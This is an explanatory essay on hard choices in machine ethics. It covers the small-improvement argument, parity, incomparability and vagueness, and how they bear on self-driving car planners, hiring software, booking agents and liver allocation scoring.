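# Hard choices in machine ethics: delivery robots, hiring systems and autonomous weapons

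## What makes a choice hard, for a person or a machine?

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines act on ethical considerations. A program that plans a route, ranks job applicants or selects a target can take account of safety, fairness or the value of a life as well as speed and cost. People in the field study which considerations should count and how to build them in. Even once the considerations and the facts are in place, there may be neither a single best option nor a tie. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, ask what this would mean for robots. Their examples of machines that could face such cases are delivery robots, recruitment chatbots and possible autonomous weapons.

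These philosophers call a choice hard when the options are comparable but neither is better, they are not equally good, and a small improvement to one would not make it the better option. Ordinary speech uses the phrase "hard choice" much more loosely.

### Important, painful and uncertain choices

Importance is the easiest feature of a choice to distinguish from hardness. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) points out that marrying the person one loves is a big choice but need not be a hard one, while choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia matters little over a lifetime but may have no correct answer.

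In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work most of this debate draws on, sets aside choices that are hard only because they are painful, such as cutting off an arm to survive. In that case the right answer is known, and the difficulty lies in acting on it. *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of difficulty. A choice is affectively hard when it calls for sorrow or regret, as when a driver has to run over a raccoon to save a child. It is volitionally hard when it takes willpower, whether to have surgery without adequate anaesthetic or to pull off a stuck plaster. It is deliberatively hard when working out what to do takes a great deal of thought, which can be true of a decision nobody feels strongly about, such as whether a couple should file a joint tax return. A choice can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another.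 If a doctor has one drug for two patients, knows it would save only one of them and cannot find out which, the reasoning is easy, because the doctor can only pick one and hope, but the choice is dreadful to make.

Other choices are difficult only because the chooser lacks information. Goodman identifies them by asking whether the choice would still be difficult for someone who knew everything relevant to it. Choosing between two shares would not be, since an investor who knew that one would return twice as much as the other would buy it. Goodman also counts ignorance about values as missing information. A donor torn between Save the Children and Greenpeace, for example, may not know which cause deserves more of her concern. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*,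 argues that this choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. On this view, the hardness is axiological, meaning that it lies in the values at stake, rather than epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the student doesn't know. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, think that all such hardness is ultimately due to ignorance.

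A delivery robot needs no willpower, and better sensors can reduce its ignorance of the road, but neither fact helps if the difficulty lies in how the options relate to each other. Chang attributes the difficulty to this relation, not to the chooser's limitations. If she is right, a hard choice is hard whether a person, a committee or a program makes it.

### The small-improvement test

It takes some care to tell such a case from an ordinary tie, because in both, neither option is better. The usual way to do this is the small-improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces hints of the test to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, and names several philosophers who later turned it into an argument about value. In Chang's version, as Goodman retells it, a diner has tasted both the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and the only thing that matters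 is which tastes better to her right now.

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet in tastiness.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the pie without it.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. Therefore the pie and the sorbet are not equally good.
5. Therefore the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.

The argument depends on step 4. If two things are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. Suppose the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty. Then the sorbet could replace the plain pie in premise 2, giving "the pie with whipped cream is better than the sorbet", which contradicts premise 3. When two options really are tied, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other, as when a penny is added to one of two identical piles of coins.

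The improvement has to be large enough for the diner to notice (Chang allows a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon), and it has to be in the respect being compared. A free umbrella makes the offer of pie more attractive without making the pie any tastier. Some earlier versions of the argument added an arbitrary sweetener, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, and Chang warns that they could be accused of equivocation.

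The test also depends on premise 1, which needs its own support. Premise 3 shows very little on its own, because an improved pie that still isn't better than the sorbet may have been the worse dessert all along. The failed improvement rules out a tie only when combined with premise 1. Epistemicists dispute premise 1 on the grounds that one dessert may be slightly better even though the diner cannot tell.

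Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with cases in which the chooser can hardly be mistaken. If someone sips a coffee and a jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her, it is odd to insist that one does without her knowing it. An opponent could accept this for drinks but not for careers or policies, so Chang adds an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent of two candidates, Aye and Bea. The members have read everything, argued at length and gathered opinions from around the world, and they conclude that neither candidate's work shows more talent. Anyone who claims that one must be better, or that the two must be exactly equal, has to explain why careful judges are wrong so regularly. This shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question, because a committee can be right that neither candidate stands out and still miss a very small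 difference.

Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. It compares two very different careers, X and Y, and assumes only that adding one dollar to X's salary cannot change X from worse than Y to better. X is better than Y if its salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. If X were either better or worse at every salary in between, a one-dollar raise would have to make it switch somewhere, which the assumption rules out. So at some salary X is neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because fifty cents more would then make X better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. So none of the three relations holds at that salary. The argument resembles the old paradox of the bald man, in which one hair never makes the difference, and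 Chang accepts that she owes a reply to anyone who attributes hard cases to vagueness in the word "better".

### Covering values, and a composer without talent

Chang's *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on the subject argues that no comparison makes sense without a covering value, the consideration in terms of which two options are compared. "A is better than B" is always short for "A is better than B with respect to V", which is why the phrase "in tastiness" appears in every premise. Her example is a piano competition with two finalists, Anastice and Beatrice, where the covering value is musical talent. A judge who cites Anastice's appearance, or the fact that she played the judge's favourite Chopin, has not justified voting for her.

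A covering value can have many parts and does not need a familiar name. "Goodness as a career" may be just a list of things such as salary, interest and time left for family life. Laitinen and Sahlgren coin the term "hiring-worthiness" for the covering value in recruitment. They think choices of delivery route typically have a covering value too, even when nobody has spelled it out.

Once someone names the covering value, the proverbial impossible comparisons turn out to be possible and sometimes easy. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, and cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. Two quite different failures can hide behind the proverb, however:

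- Things are noncomparable when they lack any covering value in the comparison at issue. The number 54 and the colour green are noncomparable with respect to tastiness, because tastiness applies to neither.
- Things are incommensurable when they lack a common unit of measurement. There is no unit in which to express what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, and yet the achievement plainly contributes more.

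Decisions rarely involve noncomparable pairs, but they often involve incommensurable ones. Incommensurable pairs can be easy to rank, as the pie and the achievement show, so the lack of a common unit of measurement does not by itself make a choice hard.

But what about Mozart and Michelangelo? Asked which of them was the more creative, many people would say that the question is senseless because one wrote music and the other carved stone. Chang's answer brings in an imaginary artist called Talentlessi. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's telling he is a very bad composer, and Michelangelo is clearly more creative than he is. A sculptor can therefore outrank a composer in creativity, which means that the difference between the two arts cannot be what makes the question about Mozart senseless. (In Chang's article of 2002 Talentlessi is a very bad sculptor, and Mozart is the one who outdoes him. The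 point is the same in reverse.)

The example establishes that creativity is a covering value for both Mozart and Michelangelo. How the two compare takes further argument. Chang proposes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which her critics dispute. Even so, Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that there is no reason to expect a sophisticated robot to be fully paralysed by a hard choice, since a difference in kind between the options does not make them incomparable.

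### Two assumptions that hard choices break

Two standard assumptions about value rule out the dessert case. The first is trichotomy, the thesis that if two things are comparable, one must be better than the other or they must be equally good. Chang finds that almost everyone takes it for granted, and attributes part of its appeal to an analogy with length, in which one stick must be longer than another, shorter, or the same length. The second is completeness, an axiom of decision theory on which an agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

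Write A ≻ B for "A is better than B" and A ~ B for "A and B are equally good". Trichotomy holds that for comparable A and B

A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ~ B.

Premise 1 of the test rules out the first two possibilities, and premises 2 and 3 together rule out the third. Since the pie and the sorbet share a covering value, they are a counterexample. If A ≻ B instead means "the agent prefers A to B" and A ~ B means "the agent is indifferent between A and B", the same steps show that her preferences are incomplete.

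A defender of trichotomy can answer that the pie and the sorbet were never comparable, so the thesis does not apply to them. This answer requires "comparable" to mean more than sharing a covering value, and Chang calls those who give it incomparabilists. Because completeness covers every pair, its defenders cannot give the same answer and have to reject a premise instead.

Wang uses baskets of fruit to show the difference between a tie and a gap. A shopper doesn't prefer either of two baskets, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. She might be indifferent between them, which is a tie, or have no settled preference, which is a gap. Adding an orange to the first basket can show which it is. If she likes oranges and was indifferent, she should now choose the first basket. If she still has no preference, she didn't consider the original baskets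 equal. The difference between apples and oranges doesn't settle the matter, because two shoppers can agree that the fruits differ in kind and still disagree about whether the baskets tie.

If a shopper's preferences over a finite set of baskets are complete and transitive (transitive means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), they can be represented by a utility function, which gives higher numbers to baskets she prefers and equal numbers to baskets she considers equally good. But for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a single number per basket can't represent a pair that she neither ranks nor considers equally good. A system that gives each option one score, for instance by a weighted sum of several objectives, therefore produces a ranking or a tie for every pair.

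Hard choices also limit what an observer can learn about preferences from behaviour. Goodman imagines Alice, who picks apple pie over lemon sorbet on taste alone. On the standard model, an observer may infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty as the sorbet. If the observer also learns that she likes pie better with cream, they may predict that she will tend to pick pie with cream over sorbet. But if she found neither dessert tastier, and didn't find them equally tasty either, her choice supports neither conclusion.

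Wang mostly describes hard choices in terms of what an agent prefers, and Chang in terms of what is better. The two are nearly the same for a person choosing her own dessert, but they may differ for a machine acting on someone's behalf. If hardness depends on preferences, the machine has to find out whether its user has a gap, and two users may well differ. If it depends on value, the gap may exist whatever the user prefers, which seems the more natural way to think about the committee comparing Aye and Bea.

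### One word, several meanings

Writers use "incommensurable" in conflicting ways. The idea began with the Pythagoreans, who found that no integers could express the proportion between two lengths in a regular pentagon. Chang stays close to this origin and uses the word only for things without a common unit, as do Laitinen and Sahlgren. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 work is a standard reference, used it for pairs where neither is better and the two are not equally good. Tenenbaum, Wang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follow Raz, so the pie and the achievement are incommensurable for Chang and commensurable for Wang. In writing on AI safety, the word can be looser still. *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a post presenting a 2025 journal article, applies it to considerations so different in kind that no single metric can meaningfully compare them. Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*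 (2013) describes the whole collection as "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The safest default is the narrow sense, lacking a common unit, though Wang means more by the word.

### Are hard choices really hard?

Many choices that pass the test don't trouble anyone. Tenenbaum remarks that only "a rather anxious gourmet" would call it hard to choose between a lemon tart and an eclair. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. If a traveller finds neither better, and a slightly lower fare to Lisbon doesn't change that, it is entirely appropriate just to pick one. Sartre's student faces a choice with the same structure, but for him tossing a coin seems wrong.

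Chrisoula Andreou went further in 2024 and questioned whether incommensurability, in Raz's sense, makes choices distinctively hard. Andreou argues that any real challenge posed by options that cannot be ranked can also arise among options that can. This is a reply to the view that unrankable options make a choice distinctively hard because the chooser cannot do justice to each good by weighing it and letting the heavier side win. Tenenbaum finds the argument compelling as far as regret goes. Someone who must either visit an ailing aunt or help a brother with a newborn baby will have serious regrets whichever she chooses. So will a parent who leaves a dying grandmother behind to save his children from the Nazis, even though the right choice may be clear in his case.

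Tenenbaum still thinks something needs to be explained. Mary, an academic, has advised many colleagues on early retirement and has always concluded that neither retiring nor staying on was better for them. When she considers her own retirement, she has every reason to expect the same conclusion, yet it would be bizarre for her to just pick without thinking. She does not spend the time checking her earlier reasoning for mistakes, as an investor might when already fairly sure which portfolio is better. She keeps weighing the grandchild against the students, although she already believes that both options are permissible.

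Andreou doubts that the word "hard" fits these choices, but does not question their structure. Neither the pie nor the sorbet is better, and they are not equally good, so completeness fails even if the diner chooses in a second and never thinks of it again. For machine design, this structure matters more than whether the choice is called hard. A travel program that scores Lisbon a fraction of a point above Barcelona misrepresents how the two compare for this traveller, though the holiday may be just as good.

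## Is there a fourth way for options to compare?

If the small-improvement test is sound, none of the three usual relations holds between the pie and the sorbet, so how they compare remains open. Philosophers give five main explanations of such cases, and four of them keep trichotomy. One option may be better although nobody can tell which, the two may tie on a coarse scale, they may not be comparable at all, or the word "better" may be too vague to yield an answer. Chang's explanation, the fifth, rejects trichotomy by adding a fourth relation to the usual three.

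### Ignorance

Donald Regan argued in 1997 for complete comparability, the view that one of the three usual relations always holds, however hard it is to find out which. *Epistemicism and Commensurability* (Forrester, 2022) defends a similar view, epistemicism. Part of its appeal is that it gives value the same three-way structure as length, weight and age, which leaves it with less to explain than a theory that adds gaps or a new relation.

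Another argument for the same conclusion starts from the theory of vagueness. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that a vague word like "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Flanigan and Halstead (2018) argue in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* that if epistemicists are right, the options in small-improvement cases are comparable and no two options can be on a par.

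Chang's main reply builds on cases like the coffee and the jasmine tea. In *Hard Choices* she argues that people have first-personal authority over such matters, meaning that a person's judgment, if she is functioning normally, determines the truth within a margin of error. Chang extends this authority to serious matters too. If a patient has to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, Chang thinks the patient has the authority to judge which is more painful.

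An epistemicist can suppose that the sorbet is tastier than the pie, but by less than the diner can detect. Chang responds by making the improvement to the pie larger. If the improvement is clearly bigger than any lead the sorbet could have had without the diner noticing, and she still doesn't find the pie tastier than the sorbet, the epistemicist has to claim that she is much worse at comparing pie with sorbet than at comparing one pie with another. That claim is not absurd, since people do judge small differences more easily between similar things, but it makes her strangely unreliable about what she is enjoying right now.

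For careers and policies, where nobody has this authority, Chang relies instead on practical certainty, meaning enough confidence to act on, given the stakes. Someone on the way to work can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she would need more confidence that she hadn't left her baby in the car. Chang thinks a chooser can likewise be practically certain that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equally good. This may justify her in no longer looking for the better career, but one of them could still be better.

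### Coarse grades

The options might also be tied after all. According to Andersson and Herlitz in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Nien-hê Hsieh proposed that some values are "clumpy", meaning that they sort things into clumps without ranking them finely. Equally good items can then look as if they were on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of marking student essays. Two essays with a B are equal in grade, and correcting a few typing errors in one of them leaves it a B. Clumpiness is a simple explanation of why small improvements so often make no difference.

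The diner can taste that the cream improves the pie, which is hard to explain on this view. If the plain pie, the pie with cream and the sorbet all belong to one clump, the cream has not made the pie any tastier. If the cream lifts the pie into a higher clump, the pie with cream is tastier than the sorbet, and the plain pie and the sorbet were just tied. Clumps also have boundaries, so one small improvement can lift an option above everything in its old clump. Grades do behave like this, since enough small corrections will turn a B essay into an A, and the last of them lifts it above every remaining B. But it is hard to believe that one extra dollar of salary could lift a career above a whole class of very different ones.

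### Incomparability and the chain of sculptors

Raz's example of a choice that passes the test is between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. He concluded from the test that such options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. He also thought that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons, since part of being married is not regarding time with one's spouse as something to exchange for money. That explains why people refuse to compare some things, but their refusal does not show that the things cannot be compared.

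Chang's reply to Raz is the chaining argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with Mozart and Michelangelo:

1. Imagine a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart.
2. Mozart and the last sculptor are therefore comparable in creativity.
3. When two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
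4. Going back up the series one sculptor at a time, Mozart is comparable with each of them, and so with Michelangelo.

If the small-improvement test has already ruled out better, worse and equally good, some fourth relation must make them comparable.

Several philosophers, among them Martijn Boot, Luke Elson and Henrik Andersson, have objected to this argument. Step 3 is an obvious step to question, because it has the same form as the paradox of the bald man. Chang also needs small changes to matter somewhere in the series. The last sculptor is worse than Mozart and Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart, so at some point a slight increase in creativity must turn "worse than" into "on a par with". An incomparabilist will ask why it cannot instead turn "worse than" into "incomparable with". Chang could answer that passing from one relation to another is a smaller change than losing every relation,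 but that is close to what the argument was meant to establish.

Chang has a separate objection about choice. After struggling with a hard choice, people sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. Raz tried to explain how this is possible when the options are incomparable, such as a pear and a banana. He argued that wanting the pear is not one of the reasons that go into comparing them, but can make choosing it rational once they turn out to be incomparable. Chang thinks this counts the want twice if it was relevant from the start, and changes the question if it was not. An incomparabilist can fall back on a weaker standard, proposed by the economist Amartya Sen, on which a choice is rational as long as no available option is better. Chang rejects this too, because she thinks "not worse" can guide a choice when it is the outcome of a comparison, but not when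 it only means that the comparison failed.

### A difference that favours neither side

Chang explains parity by asking how large the difference between two options is and which of them it favours. Two options are on a par when the difference is greater than zero but favours neither. Lemon sorbet is tastier than a saucer of mud, so the difference in tastiness favours the sorbet. Between the sorbet and itself the difference is zero. There is a difference between the sorbet and the pie, because one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but Chang holds that it favours neither.

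Chang thinks parity seems puzzling because we compare values to lengths. Values have qualities as well as quantities, and she sees no reason why differences in quality and quantity should always combine to favour one option or cancel out exactly. A sceptic can accept this and still feel that "a difference without a direction" describes the hard case more than it explains it. Another objection is that parity adds a relation that nobody needs for length or weight. Elson (2017) makes a similar point in *Incommensurability as vagueness*. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we need nothing more mysterious.

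### The churches and Stonehenge

John Broome has worked out the vagueness view in most detail. His "standard configuration" is a continuous series of things, ordered by how much of some feature they have, and one thing outside the series to compare them with. In the version that Laitinen and Sahlgren retell, the series contains actual and possible churches ordered by impressiveness, and the outside thing is Stonehenge. The churches at the top are more impressive than Stonehenge and those at the bottom are less impressive. Neither description seems right for a zone of churches in between.

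In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome distinguishes two possibilities for the churches in the zone. The zone is hard if it is definitely true that neither the church nor Stonehenge is more impressive and that they are not equally impressive. It is soft if this is unsettled, as it may be unsettled whether a reddish orange is redder than a certain purple. Raz's and Chang's views both require a hard zone.

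Broome analyses softness with a standard theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. A vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, each of which draws an exact line, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On each sharpening of "more impressive", a given church is more impressive than Stonehenge, less impressive or equally impressive. It is therefore definitely true that one of these three relations holds, although there may be no answer to which one. Trichotomy still holds, and the small-improvement test fails because its first premise, that neither option is better, is not definitely true.

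Broome's best-known argument against hard zones is the collapsing argument. A hard zone would presumably have blurred edges. Near its upper edge there would be a church such that Stonehenge is definitely not more impressive than it, while it is unsettled whether the church is more impressive than Stonehenge. Broome found this suspicious. The church has the advantage over Stonehenge, and that ought to be enough to make it the more impressive of the two. He turned the thought into a principle:

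If X is definitely not more impressive than Y, then Y is either definitely more impressive than X or definitely not more impressive than X.

The principle implies that the church is definitely more impressive than Stonehenge, which contradicts the assumption that this was unsettled. So a hard zone cannot have vague boundaries. Since "more impressive" and "better" are vague, Broome concluded that there is no hard zone.

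An example of Elson's has led Broome to accept that the principle has exceptions. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays, but size doesn't matter to him beyond whether a country counts as large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France may be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France is better only if it counts as large, and whether it does is unsettled. Broome regards the example as highly contrived and thinks the principle may well hold in common cases, but he no longer treats the argument as conclusive. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, had already built a formal model that allows both vagueness and hard gaps.

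Broome gives more weight to a puzzle about Sartre's student. Suppose the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. The next day the safe route has closed, and he chooses to travel by a more dangerous one rather than stay. He has ended up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. If staying and leaving are related by a hard gap, neither choice was for a worse option, so it is difficult to say what he did wrong. If the comparison is vague instead, then on every sharpening either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route, so at least one of his choices was a mistake, even if we can't say which.

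Chang, who has a chapter in the same collection, draws the opposite lesson. Someone might turn down a banking job with a bonus to work in interior design, then later leave design for a banking job without the bonus. Chang calls this "normative leakage" and thinks it can be entirely rational, because people need to be free to change direction in life, even at some loss. This argument is persuasive for a person reconsidering her career, but less so for a program that swaps one option for another on someone else's behalf, because the program has no life to redirect and its owner bears the loss.

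Chang's other argument against vagueness concerns stipulation. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham counts as bald, someone can simply stipulate that he does, which settles the matter. But a teacher who stipulates that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled how the two compare. Defenders of vagueness have suggested that any lingering doubt comes from high stakes, or from knowing that other people would have stipulated differently. But little is at stake with the finger paintings, and Chang insists that the question itself remains open, however anyone feels about it. Anyone who thinks "more beautiful" is simply a loose expression will deny this, so the argument works best for those who already doubt that the difficulty lies in the expression.

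### Preferring either option

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, offer a model that keeps much of what Chang wants without treating parity as basic. They define value relations by which preferences are fitting. Several orderings of the same options may be permissible, because reasonable people can weigh the things that matter differently. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level. If permissible orderings disagree, Hájek and Rabinowicz call the options "incommensurable", using the term in Raz's sense.

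Suppose that only architecture and cheapness matter in choosing a holiday, and that Barcelona scores 8 for architecture and 4 for cheapness, while Lisbon scores 5 and 7. If architecture may reasonably have any weight from 40 to 60 per cent, Barcelona comes first when the weight is above 50 per cent and Lisbon when it is below. If a fare cut raises Lisbon's cheapness score to 7.5, Lisbon is better than it was on every permissible weighting, but Barcelona still comes first when architecture has a weight above about 54 per cent. So the pair passes the small-improvement test. If a larger cut raises the score to 9, Lisbon comes first on every permissible weighting and is therefore better than Barcelona.

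This is the pattern Chang describes, in which a small improvement does not settle the choice but a large one does. The model explains it without positing a difference that has no direction. In the holiday example, every permissible ordering is complete, and the gap appears only when several orderings are considered together. Chang is sympathetic to this approach but points out that it starts from the substantive claim that value should be understood through fitting attitudes.

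The model also allows for degrees. If nearly all permissible orderings favour one option, Hájek and Rabinowicz call that option "almost better". Einstein and Bach are hard to rank as geniuses, Einstein and Schumann are easier, and Einstein was plainly a greater genius than Salieri. But if A is almost better than B, and B is almost better than C, A may not be almost better than C, as this example with four options shows.

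| Place | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | C | B | A |
| 2nd | B | A | D |
| 3rd | A | D | C |
| 4th | D | C | B |

Two of the three orderings put B above A, two put C above B, and two put D above C, but all three put A above D. With more options, the majorities can be as large as one likes, short of unanimity. A designer who accepted a series of changes because almost every reasonable weighting favoured each one could end up with a product that every reasonable weighting ranks below the original. Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the idea for a similar problem in population ethics, where a series of apparent improvements leads from a large population with excellent lives to a huge one with lives barely worth living. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls their proposal a step forward but argues that it avoids that conclusion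 only with serious drawbacks.

The model leaves open which orderings are permissible. When some orderings count for more than others, Hájek and Rabinowicz choose the weights to fit value judgments they already accept, so the weights aren't evidence that those judgments are right. The model also doesn't settle the dispute with Broome. If each ordering is a sharpening of "better" instead of a permissible preference, the same table describes vagueness, and Hájek and Rabinowicz say they cannot conclusively decide between the two readings. They do give an example of a comparative with hard gaps, which don't come from vagueness. In a society where people rank above their descendants and have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors, two cousins would clearly be neither ranked nor equal. The example doesn't show that "better" has such gaps.

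### What the dispute changes for a designer

Suppose a program gives Aye and Bea, the two philosophers in Chang's appointments case, talent scores of 81.3 and 81.1. On most of these accounts, the 0.2 difference may be meaningless, but the remedy depends on the account.

If the trouble is ignorance, one candidate is better or they are exactly equal, and the program should still aim for a fine ranking but needs more or better evidence, perhaps further samples of their work. If the trouble is vagueness, more samples won't help, because "talent" doesn't fix how much originality counts against rigour. The department can settle that and give the program a sharper definition. If talent comes in clumps, the program should report grades instead of decimal scores. On Chang's view, the candidates may be on a par even when the evidence is complete and the definition is clear. Then somebody has to decide,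 and a rule that originality counts double would be a decision presented as a measurement. Raz's view also requires a decision, although Chang doubts that it could be rational. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's model, the program could keep the whole range of reasonable weights and report how far the resulting rankings agree.

Parity would also change the data that a learning system needs. A program can store a talent score for each candidate and use the scores to work out who is better or equal. Parity doesn't work like this, because it is not transitive. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly improved Michelangelo, even though the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that the training data would have to record how people judge pairs, which would make the datasets hugely complex. They call this bad news for machines meant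 to track value. Giving candidates who are on a par the same rank would not solve the problem, because it could hide small but real differences between similar candidates.

A designer cannot wait for philosophers to agree, but can try each remedy and see what happens. If assessors who disagree about Aye and Bea come to agree after reading more of their work, ignorance was at least part of the problem. If they agree once the department says what it means by talent, the definition was too loose. If they have read everything, accept the definition and still find that neither candidate is better and the two are not equal, an epistemicist can always say that a little more evidence would have shown which is better. But by then the department has a practical reason to stop collecting evidence and decide.

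## Which automated systems face hard choices, and do delivery robots?

The department comparing Aye and Bea can decide for itself because people read the scores before anyone gets a job. Many automated systems act on their scores directly. Laitinen and Sahlgren expect puzzling cases for any robot that makes "independent" choices and compares or ranks things, which on a generous reading includes a thermostat. Four conditions narrow this down. A system can face hard choices if:

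- it ranks options or selects one of them;
- more than one value bears on which option is better;
- nobody has settled how much of one value is worth giving up for how much of another;
- its output takes effect without a fresh human decision.

An exchange rate between values is settled if someone has compared the values and chosen the rate, or if the facts show that it is right. Merely entering a number doesn't settle it. Every program that adds up several objectives contains weights, so if any weight settled the rate, no such program would ever face a hard choice.

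A system that meets all four conditions may still face mostly easy choices, because some options are easy to rank even without an exchange rate, as the slice of pie and the lifetime achievement were. The conditions only identify systems in which hard choices can arise. Whether a particular choice is hard depends on the options, not on whether the system hesitates.

### From thermostats to travel advice

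A thermostat switches the heating on or off based only on the gap between the room's temperature and the temperature set on the dial. The owner weighs comfort against the fuel bill when setting the dial.

A chess engine weighs factors such as material and the safety of the king only as signs of who is likely to win. If the engine gives knights too much weight, it will lose more games, and its programmers can correct the weight.

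The planner in a self-driving car has no such measure of success. In Wang's description, it selects a trajectory at every time step by minimising a single cost, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much technical research looks for ranges of weights that work reliably across driving conditions. Crash records can show that a car is unsafe, but not how much extra risk to a cyclist a smoother ride for the passenger would justify. Wang remarks that no one claims the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk. The car also cannot hand every hard choice to the driver, because that would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. The planner therefore meets all four conditions.

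A language model that only gives advice does not face hard choices. If a traveller asks one whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, she still decides whether to follow its answer. Wang adds that the model isn't really choosing between the cities, because it predicts text and has no objective of its own to save money or enjoy the weather. The case is different if the traveller connects the model to a booking site and lets it pay. Wang doubts that even this agent is a decision-maker in the proper sense, since its structure is still that of a language model, but it probably matters more to the traveller that nobody else made the decision. Software that ranks job applicants is in a similar position to the booking agent if recruiters read only the top of the list, and so is a weapon that attacks without an operator's approval.

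### Livers, and choices made in advance

When a deceased donor's liver becomes available in the United States, someone has to decide how far it may travel. Sharing livers widely lets sicker patients anywhere in the country receive them and reduces differences between regions, but it also means longer journeys, higher costs and more risk of damage to the organ.

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated seven kinds of distribution scheme. One of them, continuous scoring, first offers the liver to patients in the most urgent categories within 600 nautical miles. It then ranks everyone else in the country by a single score:

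score = MELD − λ × distance

MELD is a standard measure of how ill a liver patient is, with higher scores for sicker patients. The parameter λ is the number of points a patient loses for each mile from the donor's hospital. For example, one hypothetical patient has a MELD score of 30 and is 100 miles away, while another has a score of 34 and is 500 miles away.

| λ | Nearer patient | Sicker patient | First offer |
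|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 34 | Sicker |
| 0.005 | 29.5 | 31.5 | Sicker |
| 0.01 | 29 | 29 | Whoever has waited longer |
| 0.02 | 28 | 24 | Nearer |

Without a rule, a coordinator on duty might find that neither patient had the better claim to the liver, and that one more MELD point for either patient would not change this. The coordinator would then face a hard choice while allocating the liver. With the rule, the program always produces a ranking, so nobody on duty has to choose. The two patients may be as hard to compare as before, but whoever set λ has already decided how to trade off urgency and distance.

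Setting λ, which happens at design time, can also be a hard choice. Bertsimas and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011, and recorded deaths, transport distances and regional differences in how ill patients were when they received a transplant. As Wang explains, plotting the results gives a trade-off curve. Designers can rule out policies off the curve, because another policy does better on one measure and no worse on the rest. Among policies on the curve, any gain on one measure means a loss on another.

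Suppose policy X leads to fewer deaths and policy Y to smaller regional differences, and a committee finds neither better. If Y could narrow the differences slightly more without adding deaths, and the committee still did not think Y better than X, it would face a hard choice. Some points on the curve are easy to reject, such as one that adds hundreds of deaths for a barely visible gain in equality. The simulations don't determine which of the remaining points to choose, and Wang notes that the researchers leave this to the policy community.

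Better evidence improves the options without settling λ. The same team developed another score that uses machine learning to predict whether a patient will die or have to leave the waiting list within three months. In simulations under the distribution policy of the time, allocating by this score instead of MELD reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year. This large gain comes from better predictions of who is in most danger, which don't determine how many miles a point of danger is worth.

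The team also tested a version of the formula that rounds distance to the nearest 50 nautical miles, so that trivial differences in location don't affect the ranking. This works for hospitals 60 and 70 miles away, which both count as 50, but it separates hospitals at 74 and 76 miles, which count as 50 and 100.

Urgency can conflict with expected benefit as well as with distance. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, points out that giving livers to the sickest patients can reduce the total years that recipients survive. Lin proposes maximising the expected benefit after transplant, unless that would mean passing over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. This exception removes the need for an exchange rate between urgency and benefit in extreme cases, but someone still has to decide how high the risk must be.

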